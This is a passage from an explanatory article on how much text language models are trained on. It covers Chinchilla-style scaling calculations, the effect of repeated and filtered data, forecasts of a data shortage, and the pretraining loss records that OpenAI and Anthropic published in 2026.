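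The totals in the last two rows are higher than the amount of human writing the models processed. Llama 4 Scout's total includes the images it was trained on. For Qwen3, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of synthetic data (training text written by a model) and another model to extract text from PDF files. Qwen3's training data also covered 119 languages, while GPT-3's was mostly English.

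OpenAI stopped publishing token counts when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so most later figures come from companies that release their models for download. The largest models may use far more tokens than those figures show. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention hundreds of trillions of tokens, but only in an analogy and without a source.

### How much of the text existed in 2020

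LLaMA is close to a direct test of what text OpenAI could have collected. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that two thirds of the model's training text came from five Common Crawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020. They cleaned these with CCNet, software that Facebook (now Meta) published in 2019. Another 15 percent came from C4, which Google had made from an April 2019 snapshot.

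Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 1.1 passes over the five snapshots and 1.06 over C4. Without repeats, the snapshots contributed about 850 billion tokens and C4 about 200 billion, or 1.05 trillion altogether. Under the Chinchilla rule, the recommended amount for GPT-3's compute is 1.0 trillion. Some pages are probably in both collections, and one of the snapshots may date from after GPT-3's release, but older snapshots could easily have replaced it. OpenAI could therefore have assembled roughly the recommended amount of web text in early 2020, using free software and a free archive.

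LLaMA's results also show that the amount of text was only part of what improved. The 13-billion-parameter version, LLaMA-13B, trained on a trillion tokens with a quarter of GPT-3's compute and beat GPT-3 on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues tried. The refitted Chinchilla formula instead predicts that LLaMA-13B's loss would be about 0.04 nats higher than GPT-3's. Better text, better training methods or both must have made up the difference.

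For a larger collection, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, from 2013 to April 2024, and kept 15 trillion tokens of English. Of these snapshots, 65 are dated 2019 or earlier. If every snapshot contributed equally, the older ones supplied about 10 trillion tokens, 34 times as many as GPT-3 processed.

These totals count a page again each time it appears in another snapshot. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, which left about 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were no better, so the team removed duplicates only within each snapshot. Two thirds of 4 trillion is about 2.7 trillion, the amount of English that Google had found in 2020 for mT5. The agreement is partly luck, since the two teams used different filters and tokenizers, but it lends some support to Google's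 count.

In 2020, OpenAI had doubted the quality of that text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues tested it in 2023 in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They extracted 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, filtering strictly and removing duplicates thoroughly. Models trained on this text alone did better than models trained on the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, scientific papers and other selected sources. Careful filtering could therefore make web pages as useful as a hand-picked collection.

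### Why small models received so much text

The Chinchilla rule recommends about 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 94 times as many. Meta estimated the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size at about 200 billion tokens, but found that the model kept improving when trained on far more.

The reason for going on is the cost of running the finished model, which Touvron and colleagues had already emphasized in 2023. Llama 3 8B shows how the trade works. Its training took

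6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

a little over twice GPT-3's compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives these terms for its limited size and limited data:

0.173 (size) + 0.032 (data) = 0.205 nats

Almost all the remaining loss comes from the model's small size, so this is a poor split of the training budget. The best split would have reduced the sum from 0.205 to 0.151 nats. Alternatively, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached 0.205 nats by processing 645 billion tokens. That would have taken 1.3 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what Meta used.

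At 2N operations per token, the smaller model uses 16 billion operations and the larger one 67 billion, a difference of 51 billion. Meta used an extra 5.9 × 10^23 operations in training to get this saving, and the smaller model makes up for them after processing about 11.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in under four months. Smaller models also need less memory, which this calculation leaves out.

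The formula predicts that Llama 3 8B's loss is only 0.014 nats higher than GPT-3's, though Llama 3 8B takes about one twenty-second as much compute to run.

The formula is less dependable this far from the Chinchilla ratio. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted it to a published set of runs with up to about 640 tokens per parameter, a third of Llama 3 8B's ratio. They left the runs with the most compute out of the fit, and the formula's predictions for those runs were typically off by about 4 percent. At a loss of 2 nats, that error is 0.08 nats, which is more than the difference between Meta's split and the best one. The size of the compromise is therefore uncertain, but the saving in running cost follows directly from the number of parameters.

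Patel and Han report that the largest developers now train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. They attribute this partly to the cost of serving users and partly to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Every attempt requires running the model, so a smaller model also makes this stage cheaper.

Meta still used compute-optimal scaling to choose the size of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Its own scaling laws recommended 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens for the available compute. Meta trained its smallest model on nearly the same amount of text, so that model's ratio of tokens to parameters was about 50 times higher. A laboratory that has already prepared 15 trillion tokens can train a second model on them at no extra cost for the text.

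### From surplus to forecast shortage

The Kaplan rule required relatively little text. On its standard reading, a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need only 1.1 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla rule raises this to 32 trillion. If the developer also wants 100 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, to save on running costs, the same compute would train a model with about 160 billion parameters on 324 trillion tokens.

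In July 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper, nostalgebraist asked in *chinchilla's wild implications* whether data was running out. He added up the datasets that laboratories had described and got about 3.2 trillion tokens. A model of PaLM's size needs around 10.8 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, more than three times that total.

Developers soon passed that number. RefinedWeb had 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone by June 2023, Llama 3 processed almost five times the essay's total by April 2024, and Qwen3 processed more than 11 times that total by April 2025. The essay had asked the right question but counted only text that laboratories had already collected, a small fraction of what they could still collect. Its total was low even for collected text, since the mT5 collection and the multilingual version of MassiveText, both in print by the end of 2021,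 were each larger.

Epoch AI's researchers tried to estimate how much text existed. Villalobos and colleagues forecast in the first version of *Will we run out of data?*, from October 2022, that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 version drops the sharp division between the two, partly because RefinedWeb and similar work had shown how useful filtered web pages could be.

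The 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues starts with the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, excludes low-quality text, and allows for several training passes over the rest. Three passes over a fifth of the web, for example, would give about 300 trillion tokens. That matches their median estimate of the effective stock, which has a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year, or earlier if models continued to be trained on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

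At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 15 trillion parameters would use 300 trillion tokens. Training it would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about 700 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 billion parameters would use the same amount of text with a hundredth of the compute. How soon text becomes scarce depends heavily on how much developers want to save on running costs by training smaller models on more text, and they can delay scarcity by accepting higher running costs.

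Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens, which include images, equal 13 percent of the median estimate and 40 percent of the lower end of its range. The forecast covers only public text and excludes private messages, company records and anything that models write.

### What repeated text is worth

The Chinchilla study left the value of repeated text to later work. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how many times they repeated the text.

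Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to four passes. In one comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models were each trained on 178 billion tokens. The model that made four passes over a quarter as much text finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the model trained entirely on new text.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, D′:

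D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R / 15.4))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. While R is small, each extra pass adds nearly U tokens to D′. As R grows, each pass adds less, and D′ can never exceed 16.4 times U.

| Passes over the text | New tokens that would be as useful, as a multiple of U |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
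| 40 | 15.2 |

By this formula, repeating the text already collected for GPT-3 and PaLM would have removed the need for more. OpenAI had 499 billion tokens stored for GPT-3, and two passes over them would have been worth about 980 billion new ones, almost the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule. For PaLM's compute budget, DeepMind suggested a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens would have taken less than four passes over PaLM's 780 billion and been worth 2.8 trillion new ones. Four passes over nostalgebraist's pool would have been worth 11.9 trillion new tokens, enough for a compute-optimal model of PaLM's size.

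These are extrapolations, because the largest model used to derive the formula was a sixteenth the size of the one DeepMind recommended. Nobody had the formula in 2020, and developers had only just stopped training language models on small collections dozens of times. But the formula makes running out of new text look like a weaker reason to stop at 300 or 780 billion tokens.

When text is limited, the best split of compute between model size and training passes changes too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes over the same text, so a developer short of text should build a somewhat smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends and train it for more passes.

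The later formula from Bryant and Liu explains more directly why too large a model does harm. With D counting repeats and U only distinct tokens, it is

L = E + (L0 − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / D^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction h / (1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L0. The first two terms of h are the familiar ones for limited model size and limited training. The third represents overfitting, and it grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. For a fixed collection of text, enlarging the model beyond a certain size therefore raises the predicted loss even with unlimited compute, whereas in the Chinchilla formula a larger model always lowers it.

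Bryant and Liu tested their formula on published language-model runs and on their own experiments, some of which used images and physical simulations. They held out about a tenth of the runs and predicted their losses. Their formula had the smallest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. On the runs from Muennighoff and colleagues that used the most compute, the 2023 formula, which corrects for repeated text, was typically off by 8 percent, compared with 9 percent for the plain Chinchilla formula.

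They also add a price for text. When text is free, their best plan is the same as Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, the best plan uses a smaller collection and more passes over it. However, they have little evidence on repeated language data at scale. Their own language experiment used simple children's stories, and among the five sets of language-model runs they used, the only public one with repeats came from Muennighoff and colleagues.

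Other work has tried to make repeated text more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They found that the best weight decay, the setting that shrinks parameters during training, was about 30 times the usual value. This kept large models from overfitting over many passes. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, this combination should eventually match the loss of the standard recipe trained on about five times as much text. The collection was less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3's, and the method uses a lot of extra compute to reduce the amount of text needed. It would appeal only to a developer that was short of text but not of chips, a situation Kaplan and colleagues had not expected.

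### Choosing better text

A large stock of text is also useful to a developer who trains on only a small part of it, because it allows stricter selection. To test how much this matters, Patel and Han took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and collection. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, since losses on different collections would not be comparable.

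For models using up to 10^19 operations each, newer text gave the same improvement as 12.0 times as much compute, and newer recipes the same as 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were mostly independent, so newer text helped both old and new recipes.

Very little of the twelvefold gain can have come from having more text. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 6 billion tokens at this budget, and the 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to already had 9 billion. The gain came from choosing 6 billion better tokens out of trillions. The later collections drew on crawls of the whole web, and their makers used better filters, including programs trained to predict which pages improve a model.

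Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. If so, the text left unused in 2020 was more valuable than calculations with the Chinchilla formula imply, since they treat every token as equally good. But OpenAI would have needed the later filters to get this benefit, and nobody had built them yet.

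The result may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb much more of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, and they cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They did not test synthetic data, which laboratories already use widely, and they consider it an open question how far such data can extend the supply of text.

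### The loss record of 2026

If text had become scarce, the loss of new models should have fallen more slowly. Outsiders could not check this until recently because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that laboratories compare their losses as a basis for shared safety standards.

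The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and gives their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is in nats per token. The figures are for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the newest models are below 0.8.

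METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) places the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 nats a year since, about seven times as fast. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates that the loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on the fitting method.

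Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. If compute grows fourfold every year and developers split it well between model size and training text, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the avoidable part of the loss will fall by 22 percent a year, so each year's drop in nats will be smaller than the last. Progress would suddenly speed up only with a burst of extra compute, better text or better methods.

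Progress was slow before 2026 and fast afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from the later stages of training. A shortage of text could have caused this plateau, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up the text-prediction stage for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. gw calls the unused computing power an overhang and objects that METR did not consider this explanation.

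gw's account fits the timing well, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. It remains a guess about events inside the company. OpenAI's chart gives each model's date and loss, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that, the curve cannot show whether OpenAI bought the improvement with more compute or got more out of each operation. Separating the effect of text would also require the number of tokens.

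The bend may also be less sharp than it looks. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI changing its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which would matter because the loss is averaged per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

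Data from a second laboratory, Anthropic, suggest that at least part of the faster fall in loss is real. Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's model losses on December 4. Techkoll, citing METR's update, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because the loss had already been falling steadily. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

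In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' capabilities but hardly changed their loss. METR's researchers have found no matching bend in two broad indices of model capability. In a December 5 note, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, which can raise test scores while barely changing the loss.
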